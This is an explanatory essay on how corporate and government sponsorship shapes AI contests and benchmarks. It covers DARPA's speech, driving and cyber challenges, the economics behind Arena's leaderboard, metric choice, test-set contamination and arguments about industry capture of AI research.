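# How corporate sponsorship of AI competitions and benchmarks shapes what the field measures

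## How prizes, benchmarks and leaderboards work, and who pays for them

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run different AI systems on the same tasks, score the answers and publish the ranking on a leaderboard. Prize contests work in much the same way but add a deadline and a reward. The field has judged much of its progress by these tests since the late 1980s. At first, government agencies usually paid for the data, computers, question writers and prizes. Now companies often do, sometimes including companies whose own products are in the ranking.

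Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that benchmarks both measure the field of AI and dominate its behaviour. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists engineers, decision-makers, regulators and journalists among the people who rely on scores, each for a different purpose. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that AI labs promote new models with their coding scores and that companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of a single test, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

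### One contest from task to ranking

Suppose a fruit importer loses money on bruised apples and wants software that can spot them. A university group agrees to run a contest for it. The task is to tell from a photograph whether an apple is bruised. The importer supplies 10,000 packing-line photographs that its inspectors have already marked "bruised" or "sound". One apple in twenty is bruised.

The organisers publish 8,000 of the photographs, with the inspectors' marks, as a training set that entrants may use however they like. They keep the other 2,000 hidden as the held-out set. A program can score perfectly on photographs it has already seen by memorising them, so only unseen ones show whether it has learned anything about bruises. Entrants upload their programs, and the organisers run them on the held-out photographs and return a score. The organisers limit the number of attempts because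 each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

Next comes the metric, the formula that turns a program's answers into that score. The obvious choice is accuracy, the share of apples the program gets right. The importer might care more about some mistakes than others, though, and could ask the organisers to count a missed bruise as ten times worse than a sound apple thrown away. Here is how two teams, Alder and Birch, would fare on the 2,000 hidden photographs, next to a useless program that calls every apple sound:

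| Entry | Bruised apples missed (of 100) | Sound apples rejected (of 1,900) | Accuracy | Penalty points, a missed bruise counting ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 10 | 97.5% | 410 |
| Birch | 10 | 70 | 96.0% | 170 |
| Always "sound" | 100 | 0 | 95.0% | 1,000 |

Alder wins on accuracy and Birch wins, easily, on penalty points. The photographs and the programs are the same in both cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form of such a score as an average error:

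$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *f* is the program, *x* a photograph, *y* the inspector's mark, *n* the number of hidden photographs, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch between the program's answer and the mark. Choosing a metric means choosing ℓ. If the penalty is 1 for every mistake, Alder's error is 50 divided by 2,000, or 0.025.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions under which that number is a fair estimate of how Alder would do on further apples: the program has had no contact with the held-out photographs, the photographs are independent random draws from one stream of apples, and there are enough of them. With 2,000 photographs, luck alone typically moves a score like Alder's by about a third of a percentage point, so a lead of a tenth of a point would mean very little. The conditions cover only this stream of apples, so the estimate may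 not hold for another packing line with different lamps.

The organisers rank the entries by accuracy, publish the leaderboard and pay Alder the prize. If they leave the site open afterwards, the contest becomes a standing benchmark and later teams gradually improve on the record. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) reports the linguist Mark Liberman's observation that scores on a shared task often improve at a steady percentage rate until they level off at a ceiling set by the quality of the data. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, has reached that stage. The best programs read about 99.87 per cent of its digits correctly, and researchers regard it as solved.

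Researchers call this arrangement of a shared dataset, an agreed metric and a neutral scorer the common task method. A prize attached to it is an inducement prize, which rewards whoever reaches a stated target, whereas a Nobel Prize rewards work already done. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 inducement prizes. Sponsors had awarded 12 in full, after a median of three years, and one in part; two had gone unawarded and three were still running.

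Tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only partly follow this pattern. Developers choose the enormous collections of text they train their models on, and the benchmark supplies only the questions. If those questions are on the open web, the training text may already include them, and a developer who wants a better rank can add them deliberately. The leaderboard company Arena uses no answer key. Visitors type a request, compare what different models produce and rate the results.

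### What a sponsor can give, and what comes back

Prize money is the most visible contribution to a competition, but it can be among the smallest. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) itemises the budget of a 2020 contest in which some 300 participants built programs to run a power network. The data cost €70,000, the engineering €120,000, and the design and scientific expertise €170,000. Prizes, travel and the conference together cost roughly €30,000, under 8 per cent of the total. A company would probably gain more influence over such a contest by lending data and engineers than by funding the prizes.

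A prize brings its sponsor attention, a look at potential recruits, and sometimes the winning method itself. Richard and colleagues note that private organisers may ask entrants to surrender their intellectual property in exchange for the money. Escalante and Kruchinina (2023) write in *Academic Competitions* that very large prizes attract many entrants and publicity, but that nobody has shown they attract better work, and that a crowded leaderboard makes it more likely that somebody wins by luck.

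A sponsor that supplies the data gets many teams working on its own problem, as Netflix did when it offered a million dollars for a better version of its film recommender. Donating computing power costs a sponsor less. Richard and colleagues tell organisers that donated time on the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon is relatively easy to obtain, and the donor probably gains a few hundred entrants who have learned to use its service. A host runs the website, collects the entries and computes the scores. This gives it a record of participants' skills, which employers value. Kaggle, one of the leading commercial hosts, tracks its participants' performance and also serves as a recruiting tool.

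Only the developer of a commercial AI model can give others access to it. In return, the developer can learn about weaknesses before its customers do, and it can attach conditions. A developer can also pay an outside group to make a benchmark, which gives it a test of an ability it cares about under another organization's name. The developer may then own the questions or see them. OpenAI secretly paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

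The newest form of sponsorship is investment in the organiser. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, from investors including the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). These investors own part of a business that also depends on payments from the industry it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue from Arena's paid evaluation service at $100 million in June. The service sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on visitors' feedback, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). When Arena announced the October round, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role.

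### Task, metric and claim

Corporate support can affect the task, the metric, and the claims people make from the scores. These are best considered separately because a sponsor can get the result it wants by influencing only one of them.

In the apple contest, the importer chose bruises as the task because they cost it money. Growers might have preferred a contest on orchard disease, and shoppers one on pesticide residue. Once 8,000 carefully marked photographs of bruises are freely available, students looking for a project will find bruises easier to work on, perhaps for years. The metric determined which program counted as best. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019), a statistical guide for hosts, covers designing the data and choosing the metric as two parts of the host's job, and gives the host's return on investment as one reason to plan well.

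The last step is making a claim from the results. Suppose the importer's press office announces that AI now inspects fruit better than people do. The leaderboard included no human inspectors, and the inspectors' own marks served as the right answers, so the ranking could not show a program beating them. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the problem as *M(F)* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* of a set of programs *F* supports an inference *I* only together with some assumptions *A*. Their main example is ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into categories. A better ImageNet score supports the claim that "computers have improved at recognising images" only on the assumption that ImageNet's photographs and categories represent others well, and someone has to check that they do.

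Claims also depend on which scores people hear about. In a paper for the FAccT conference, Baack and colleagues (2026) point out that with each new model, developers feature benchmark results prominently in press releases, company blogs and system cards (documents that describe the model), despite growing doubts about whether common benchmarks reflect real-world performance. A developer that ran thirty tests and published only its best five results would shape the public's idea of progress without changing any task or metric.

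### Influence with and without intent

Companies sometimes deliberately try to shape the published results. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (relayed in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies were worried about trade secrets, which may be a good reason, but they were still trying to influence what evaluators reported.

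Sponsorship can also influence what gets measured without anyone intending it. The university group needs funding again next year and knows that importers pay for bruise detection, while no one has ever offered to pay for a contest on pesticide residue. So it proposes another bruise-detection contest, this time on pears, without the importer asking for it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator called Andy who, halfway through his work, gets a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating. Andy worries that anything short of a glowing report will lose him the job and any later invitation to evaluate, and he writes a favourable one, which could happen even if the company never mentioned the report. *Benchmarking is Broken* makes a related point that test designers under pressure for impressive results may pick examples that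 favour certain kinds of system, "intentionally or not".

An email or a contract clause can prove that a sponsor deliberately interfered, and a rule can forbid such interference. When organisers merely guess what a sponsor would like, they leave no such document. Any effect would show up only as a pattern across many contests, and a sponsor who truthfully denies interfering may still have changed the outcome.

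### From state money to commercial rankings

Histories of the subject usually begin with Britain's Longitude Act of 1714, which offered a reward for a way to find longitude to within half a degree. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) recounts that a benchmark in computing was originally a program that buyers ran on several machines to decide which one to buy. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran its first speech-recognition benchmark in 1987, and with its sponsorship and IBM's data the common task method spread through speech recognition and machine translation. Another US government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, started its TREC contests in text search in the early 1990s, and DARPA offered a prize for self-driving vehicles in 2004. Large amounts of company money followed in the same decade, with the Netflix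 Prize and with Kaggle, founded in 2009 to run contests as a service. The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, set off the present boom in 2012, when a neural network beat every rival method. AI laboratories later began to make or commission tests themselves. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. By then, ranking models had also become a business. Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

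### Three views of the money

One view is that sponsored tests advance research because they give rival teams the same data, a score that no team controls and a reason to take part. A second is that the money steers research toward whatever sponsors want to buy, sell or advertise, even when the contest is run fairly. A third is that benchmarks often fail to measure the ability they are named after, and so mislead everyone, including those who pay for them.

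People who hold the first two views can agree on every detail of a particular contest and still disagree about what researchers would have worked on without the sponsor, and whether that would have been better. The dispute with the third view is over construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reports that roughly half of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition. If scores are that loosely tied to abilities, a sponsor can lead researchers to pursue a higher score and still not get the ability it wanted. Changing who pays might solve the problem of a sponsor steering research, but it would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

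## The case for sponsored contests, from DARPA's speech tests to its cyber challenge

The view that sponsored tests advance research rests largely on the record of DARPA, which has paid for AI contests since the late 1980s. Speech and language researchers then had a poor reputation with funders. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech scientist, Liberman traces that reputation to John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and his 1969 letter on speech recognition did even more damage. In the letter he wrote, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," and accused researchers of selling glamour to careless funders and building elaborate systems that did very little or failed for reasons nobody could identify.

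### The speech tests

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which took up speech recognition in 1972, ran experiments by testing rival programs on the same recordings and scoring them with a fixed formula. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, applied this method to competing laboratories. DARPA paid for the recordings and much of the research. Every team trained its system on the same material, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held back the test recordings and scored the results. The teams then met to explain what they had tried.

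One early task, Resource Management, consisted of spoken questions to a naval database. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, reprints some of them, including "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The usual score for such a task is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a system transcribes the Galveston question as "How many chips were Galveston May the third". It replaced "ships", dropped "in" and inserted "the", making three errors in eight words, or 37.5 per cent. Anyone with the correct transcript can repeat the calculation, so a laboratory gains no advantage by promoting its system persuasively.

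Many researchers hated this method at first. According to Liberman, they complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Some of the same people later tested their own systems every hour, and groups without DARPA funding asked to join. By 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary with 94 per cent accuracy, without first adapting to the speaker. DARPA went on to use the method for text search, summarisation, translation and many other tasks.

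Liberman credits the method with three benefits besides better systems. Newcomers could start work at once because someone else had already defined the task and collected the data. Researchers came to share goals and assumptions. Officials could see slow but measurable improvement, which justified steady funding over decades in which speech technology had no very successful product. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) says that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

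It is harder to know how much of the technical progress came from the contests. Over the same years, computers became much faster and far more digital text became available. IBM had also been working this way privately for more than a decade before Wayne's programme. Wayne (2000), in *Multilingual Topic Detection and Tracking*, reported "enormous progress" within three years on software that finds and follows news stories, and credited shared data and objective tests. But he was describing the kind of programme he had built. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, recognised that the DARPA evaluations had raised the stakes for the whole field and reported the claim that they had improved performance, but she thought such laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

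Some admirers of the common task method go further and say that machine learning has succeeded essentially where researchers have used the method systematically. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that the method caused the success. The method works best on problems with plentiful data and easily scored answers, and learning programs would probably have done well on those anyway.

The history of neural networks, which were out of fashion for long periods, provides better evidence. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) report colleagues' suggestion that the field was slow to accept neural networks because it had no way to tell whether they were a good idea. They add that shared benchmarks have been good for neural networks. If a test is open to everyone, a method can win before most researchers believe in it, as neural networks did at ImageNet in 2012.

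### The argument in premises

The argument that people draw from this history has four premises, although its defenders seldom set them out.

Researchers tend to overrate their own systems when they judge them. A scorer who has no entry in the contest and keeps the answers hidden from contestants prevents this.

Premise 2: A clear target, with shared resources or a prize, attracts capable people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

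Premise 3: Methods that win on the contest's data also tend to win on other data, so the result is useful outside the contest.

Premise 4: Shared data and independent scoring cost more than most research groups can pay, so many contests would not happen without a sponsor.

Conclusion: Sponsored contests make research advance faster than it otherwise would.

Without the premise about cost, this would be an argument for testing but not for sponsorship. IBM's behaviour supports that premise. Liberman says that from the mid-1980s Jelinek tried to share the expense of dictionaries and translated texts with outsiders, because even IBM found them costly. In 1989, with no leaderboard to win, the company donated its collection of Canadian parliamentary debates, matched sentence by sentence in English and French, to a data-sharing project run by the Association for Computational Linguistics.

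Wayne's programme is good evidence for using a neutral scorer, but weaker evidence that contests attract newcomers, because DARPA paid many of the participants directly. The driving challenges are a better test of that second claim.

### The driving challenges

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA wanted vehicles that could carry supplies through dangerous areas with no soldier on board. Its existing contractors were not close to building them, so it offered a cash prize to any eligible team whose vehicle could drive itself over a set course.

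| Year | Prize | Course | Finalists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $1 million | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 15 | None finished; the best covered just over 7 miles |
| 2005 | $2 million | 132 miles of desert near Primm, Nevada | 23 | 5 finished, 4 of them within the ten-hour limit |
| 2007 | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 finished |

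The vehicle that did best in 2004, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck on an embankment. DARPA kept the prize money and announced a second race. Nineteen months later, 22 of the 23 finalists went further than the Humvee had, and a Stanford University car called Stanley won in just under seven hours. Lenient scoring could not have produced that improvement, because the test was whether a vehicle reached the end of the course.

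The entrants are the best evidence that contests attract newcomers. An insurance company from Louisiana sponsored and helped build the car that came fourth in 2005. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered a pickup truck in the desert races and became dissatisfied with the available sensors. He designed a spinning laser scanner that measures distances in every direction, and most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one. A conventional research grant probably would not have reached either team.

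Established companies also took part. Volkswagen gave Stanford the car and engineering help, and Intel also backed the team. General Motors, Caterpillar and the parts maker Continental backed the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007. Oshkosh, which builds trucks for the US military, entered its own truck. These companies got publicity and a close look at a technology that might matter to them, while DARPA got far more engineering than its prize money could have bought. Prize money alone was not enough for the last contest, so DARPA also gave selected teams development funding in advance.

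The courses left out much of ordinary driving. Shortly before the start of each desert race, DARPA gave each team a file of satellite-navigation points marking the route, and the vehicles met no oncoming traffic. The 2007 course added junctions, parking and other moving cars, some with professional drivers, but it had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights. Finishing it was strong evidence that a car could handle an orderly street, but gave almost no indication of how the car would react to a child running into the road.

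Google hired several of the leading competitors when it began its self-driving car project in 2009. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, ran the project, and Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, later became its technical lead. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Uber recruited dozens of Carnegie Mellon roboticists in 2015. Three years later, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and US investigators found that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It would be unfair to blame a race held eleven years earlier for her death, but nobody could have learned from that race whether a car would cope with a pedestrian crossing as she did.

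The military did not get what it wanted by Congress's 2015 deadline. Almost all of its ground combat vehicles still had crews, and the civilian taxi business had become the main beneficiary of the races. That counts in favour of contests as a way to advance research in general, because the benefits went well beyond the sponsor's purpose.

DARPA's races seem to have helped self-driving cars by bringing scattered researchers together and showing technology companies that the problem was worth serious investment. The usual objection is that the cars were coming anyway, and the field did exist before the races. In 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did nearly all the steering while they worked the pedals, and a German team made a long motorway journey with little human help. Nobody knows how many years of development the races saved.

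### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's most recent large AI contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much other software depends. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, a system earned points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and repairing it correctly, with further credit for speed and accuracy. The rules prohibited human help during the scored run.

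In 2024, DARPA chose seven finalists and gave each one $2 million to improve its system. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* records the award to Trail of Bits. The prizes for the final totaled another $8.5 million, according to DARPA (2025). Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung's research arm, won first place and $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean specialists, won $1.5 million.

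Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed access to their AI models and technical advice. The contest ranked the teams' complete systems, and a team could use different companies' models for different parts of the job. The suppliers were therefore not ranked against each other, although each had an interest in showing that its models were useful for security work. The sums involved were also small. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the finalists' spending on language models at $82,000, out of $359,000 for all computing in the final round. A large AI company could easily donate that much, and the teams could have paid it out of their $2 million awards.

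The organisers planted flaws in real programs so that they would know the right answers. The finalists' systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired 11 of these in Java programs but none in C programs. The comparison is rough, because the numbers are small and the planted flaws came in both languages. But it suggests that the systems' average performance on planted flaws would have been a poor guide to their performance on real flaws in C, which is used to write a great deal of basic software.

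Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA calculated that each successful task cost about $152. That figure is a fair estimate of the cost of running a finished system, but it covers only computing in the final round and leaves out the years of research before it.

Four of the systems became freely available on the day of the announcement, and the others were due to follow. DARPA had set aside a further $1.4 million for participants who could show that their technology was in use on critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop. Such an incentive is unusual in an AI contest, and sensible, because the leaderboard alone could not show whether the people who maintain hospital or water systems would trust an automatic repair.

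### Whether a winning method wins elsewhere

A contest teaches the field very little if the winning program succeeds only on that contest's photographs or recordings. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes up this problem in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt first grants nearly all of the critics' objections to benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and rely on poorly paid annotators. Hardt is especially drawn to the claim that benchmarks serve industry's aims and give large technology companies an advantage. "All of this is true," Hardt writes. Yet the field has plainly advanced by competing on benchmarks, and Hardt asks why that worked.

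A held-out test set is supposed to stay hidden, but machine learning researchers put popular ones online and reused them repeatedly for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks. According to statistical theory, this much reuse should have made CIFAR-10 scores much less meaningful.

Hardt answers that the ranking of models carries over to other data, even though their scores do not. The models that do best on CIFAR-10 are largely the ones that do best on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand categories, and a model's rank on ImageNet is a good guide to its rank on many other datasets. Researchers then used messy web pictures to build ImageNot, a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet in almost everything but size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from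 scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order.

Scores are much less stable than rankings. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley made a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried, while the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

In the apple contest, Alder would probably still beat Birch on accuracy at another packing house, but its accuracy might fall from 97.5 per cent to 88. An importer could safely use the ranking to choose between the two programs. But if the importer had promised a supermarket that no more than 3 per cent of its apples would be misjudged, that drop would break the promise. Speech researchers have long known of the same problem, a wide gap between systems' performance in shared tests and on the sponsor's own recordings.

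So the premise that winning methods transfer holds up well for comparisons between methods, at least in image recognition, where most of this evidence comes from. The evidence does not support claims that a system has a certain percentage accuracy in the real world, or that it is better than a person. A stable ranking of methods also would not prove that the test measures the ability in its title (construct validity).

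Hardt also thinks language models have undermined the old stability. In the ImageNet period everyone trained on the same pictures, whereas developers of language models each choose their own training text. A weaker model may therefore come first because it was trained on more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared. This is practical only for someone able to train each model, which for commercial models usually requires the developer's cooperation.

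Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with an average of 1.4 against 1.6. Now someone adds a weaker model, C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and second on the two that B wins. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Voting theorists have long studied this kind of problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its ranking must be to such irrelevant changes.

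Finally, organisers are running short of people who can mark the strongest models' answers. They can use another model as the judge, but models give higher marks to answers like their own. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. A sponsor who wants trustworthy marks for such models will still have to pay experts for them.

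### Whether a public sponsor is different

Most of the best evidence for sponsored contests comes from a government agency, DARPA, so a company cannot simply cite that record to defend its own benchmark. But DARPA had its own interests too. It paid for speech tests about warships and, from 1991, for research on text search to help intelligence analysts. A large programme it began in 2005 concentrated on Arabic and Mandarin. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* says that ARPA-H, a government health research agency, joined the AI Cyber Challenge in March 2024 to help shape it. By choosing tasks, these agencies steered research toward their own missions, much as the fruit importer steered it toward bruises. Some critics trace a monoculture in AI research to the speech programme.

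DARPA wanted technology that the armed forces could use, and would have suffered if a flattering test had led it to buy something useless. Reiter (2020), in *25 years of information extraction*, describes attempts by US government funders to introduce harsher and more realistic measures. In two cases, the researchers being tested did not want them. For summarisation, the funders promoted Pyramid, in which people check whether a summary contains the important content. Researchers preferred ROUGE, an automatic score that mostly counts words shared with a reference summary. ROUGE was still widely used in 2019, while Pyramid was rarely used. In another government-funded evaluation, on extracting facts from text, scores for identifying events were below 15 per cent, and Reiter quotes the suggestion that participants were embarrassed to report them.

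A private sponsor can have the same reason as DARPA to want an accurate score. Netflix planned to use a better recommender, so a misleading score would have wasted its money. A company that pays for the test that ranks its own model has the opposite incentive, because a higher score helps sales whether or not the model has improved. On this evidence, whether a sponsor is public or private matters less than whether it would lose or gain from an inflated result.

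Public officials face some of that temptation too. A programme manager has to persuade superiors and Congress that the money is producing results, and Liberman lists proof of gradual progress among the main attractions of the common task method. DARPA had good reason to want the race to look like a success, even though it had no reason to care whether Carnegie Mellon or Stanford won. Wayne's arrangement partly solved this problem by leaving the scoring to NIST, a separate agency whose budget did not depend on good speech results. A company could do something similar by paying for a contest and leaving the questions, the scoring and the announcement of results to people it does not control.

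Sponsored contests depend partly on the person running them. Church says that Wayne did much more than run competitions, and that his work was so subtle that researchers might not appreciate it until it was gone. By 2017, Church thought that consumer markets were already overtaking government funding and that researchers would have to find new ways to be relevant to sponsors.

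## The case that industry money steers what is measured

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, quote Church's remark that "NIST no longer matters," referring to the agency that scored DARPA's speech tests. According to them, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $20 billion or more. People who believe that company money on this scale steers research call the result capture, meaning that those who judge or study an industry come to serve its interests, whether or not they intend to.

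Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, made the broadest version of this case in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. In her view, anyone who studies modern AI therefore depends on those companies, which gives them influence over what universities learn about AI and the business behind it. She compared this to the US military's influence over American science during the Cold War, so her argument would also apply to DARPA.

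### From dependence to dropped questions

The argument starts with the cost of research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that training a language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a size it calls modest, cost well over $1.3 million. In a later thread on social media, Whittaker wrote that academics can either pay full price for such resources or get them cheaply by taking a job or joint post at a large company. Many leave universities altogether, and the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020.

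Dependence on industry matters more because most leaderboards rank by accuracy alone, which keeps small, cheap systems from winning. Suppose a third team in the apple contest, Cherry, reaches 97 per cent after training on only 500 of the 8,000 photographs. Alder still wins with 97.5 per cent, because the leaderboard doesn't record how much data each team used. If the rules let entrants add their own data, a supermarket chain with ten million photographs of apples may beat both. The importer's choice of score favours whoever has the most photographs, even though the importer has not interfered in the contest.

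Researchers used to publish learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Cherry would have looked very good on such a graph. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced learning curves.

Koch and Peterson date the decisive change to AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but training on graphics chips allowed its makers to go from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. Other methods, such as support vector machines, could not make the same use of the chips or of bigger datasets. Koch and Peterson estimated the number of papers published on each family of methods between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many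 layers, rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other families stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

After that, a researcher who needed a record score to get published did best to adjust the current winner. Companies had a similar reason to prefer proven methods to new ideas. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because the gains might shrink "but at least you are guaranteed". Few people now had a career reason to ask how a system reached its answers, or how little data and electricity it needed.

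Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning a field in which one approach has taken over. They trace its beginnings to DARPA's decision to score everything by accuracy, so company money is only part of their explanation. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a newer paper on the same history, describes how benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled. The networks were also so opaque that reviewers found it hard to judge them by anything except a score, which made benchmarks even more important.

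Research grants are another route of influence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) use the tobacco industry as their model and argue that scientists who need a company's money will adjust their questions to suit that company. They say they cannot prove that technology companies intend this, but they think it happens regardless of intent. Google has used the same reasoning against its critics. It questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability solely because Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google, was paying for it.

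### How large the companies' share is

Nobody seriously disputes that industry's presence has grown. The table gives the main measurements, most of which end around 2020.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The ten largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time for which a company, alone or with a university, held the best score on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
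| Highly cited machine learning papers with a company author | 24% (2008–09) | 55% (2018–19) |

The benchmark figures cover image recognition, translation, robotics and several other areas. In sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), universities held the record 77 per cent of the time until 2017. Since 2020 they have never held it without a company partner. The figures include joint work under industry, which makes the companies' lead look somewhat bigger than it would if joint work were counted separately.

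Stanford University's AI Index provides more recent evidence, attributing nearly 90 per cent of 2024's notable models to industry and more than 90 per cent of 2025's. Companies also have considerable influence over which scores the public sees. Eleven large developers highlighted 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases in 2025, and 63 per cent of those benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. This is some evidence against the monoculture thesis, which implies that developers would all chase the same few scores. It fits Whittaker's broader complaint better, because a developer that picks its own tests doesn't need to influence anyone else's.

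A company influences what the field measures more directly by supplying a test than by winning one. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, tracked which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Koch discusses it in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). The paper measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if researchers used every dataset equally and close to 1 if nearly all of them used the same one. The coefficient rose within most research communities. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Those institutions included both companies and elite universities, so the paper is good evidence that a few institutions supply the field's tests but weaker evidence that companies do.

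Aitken and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from the 829 at EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded who had produced the datasets, pretrained models and previous best scores that each paper relied on. Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pretrained model, and companies make nearly all of those models. Companies produced only 13.3 per cent of that year's papers in the field's main archive, but their share of the work the sampled papers relied on was more than three times as high.

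The threefold ratio is less striking than it sounds because it depends on the choice of baseline. The archive includes workshops and small meetings, whereas 44 of the 100 sampled EMNLP papers had at least one company author. At that level of the field, one would expect companies to supply much of what everyone uses. The figure of 87 is stronger evidence of dependence because it doesn't require a baseline.

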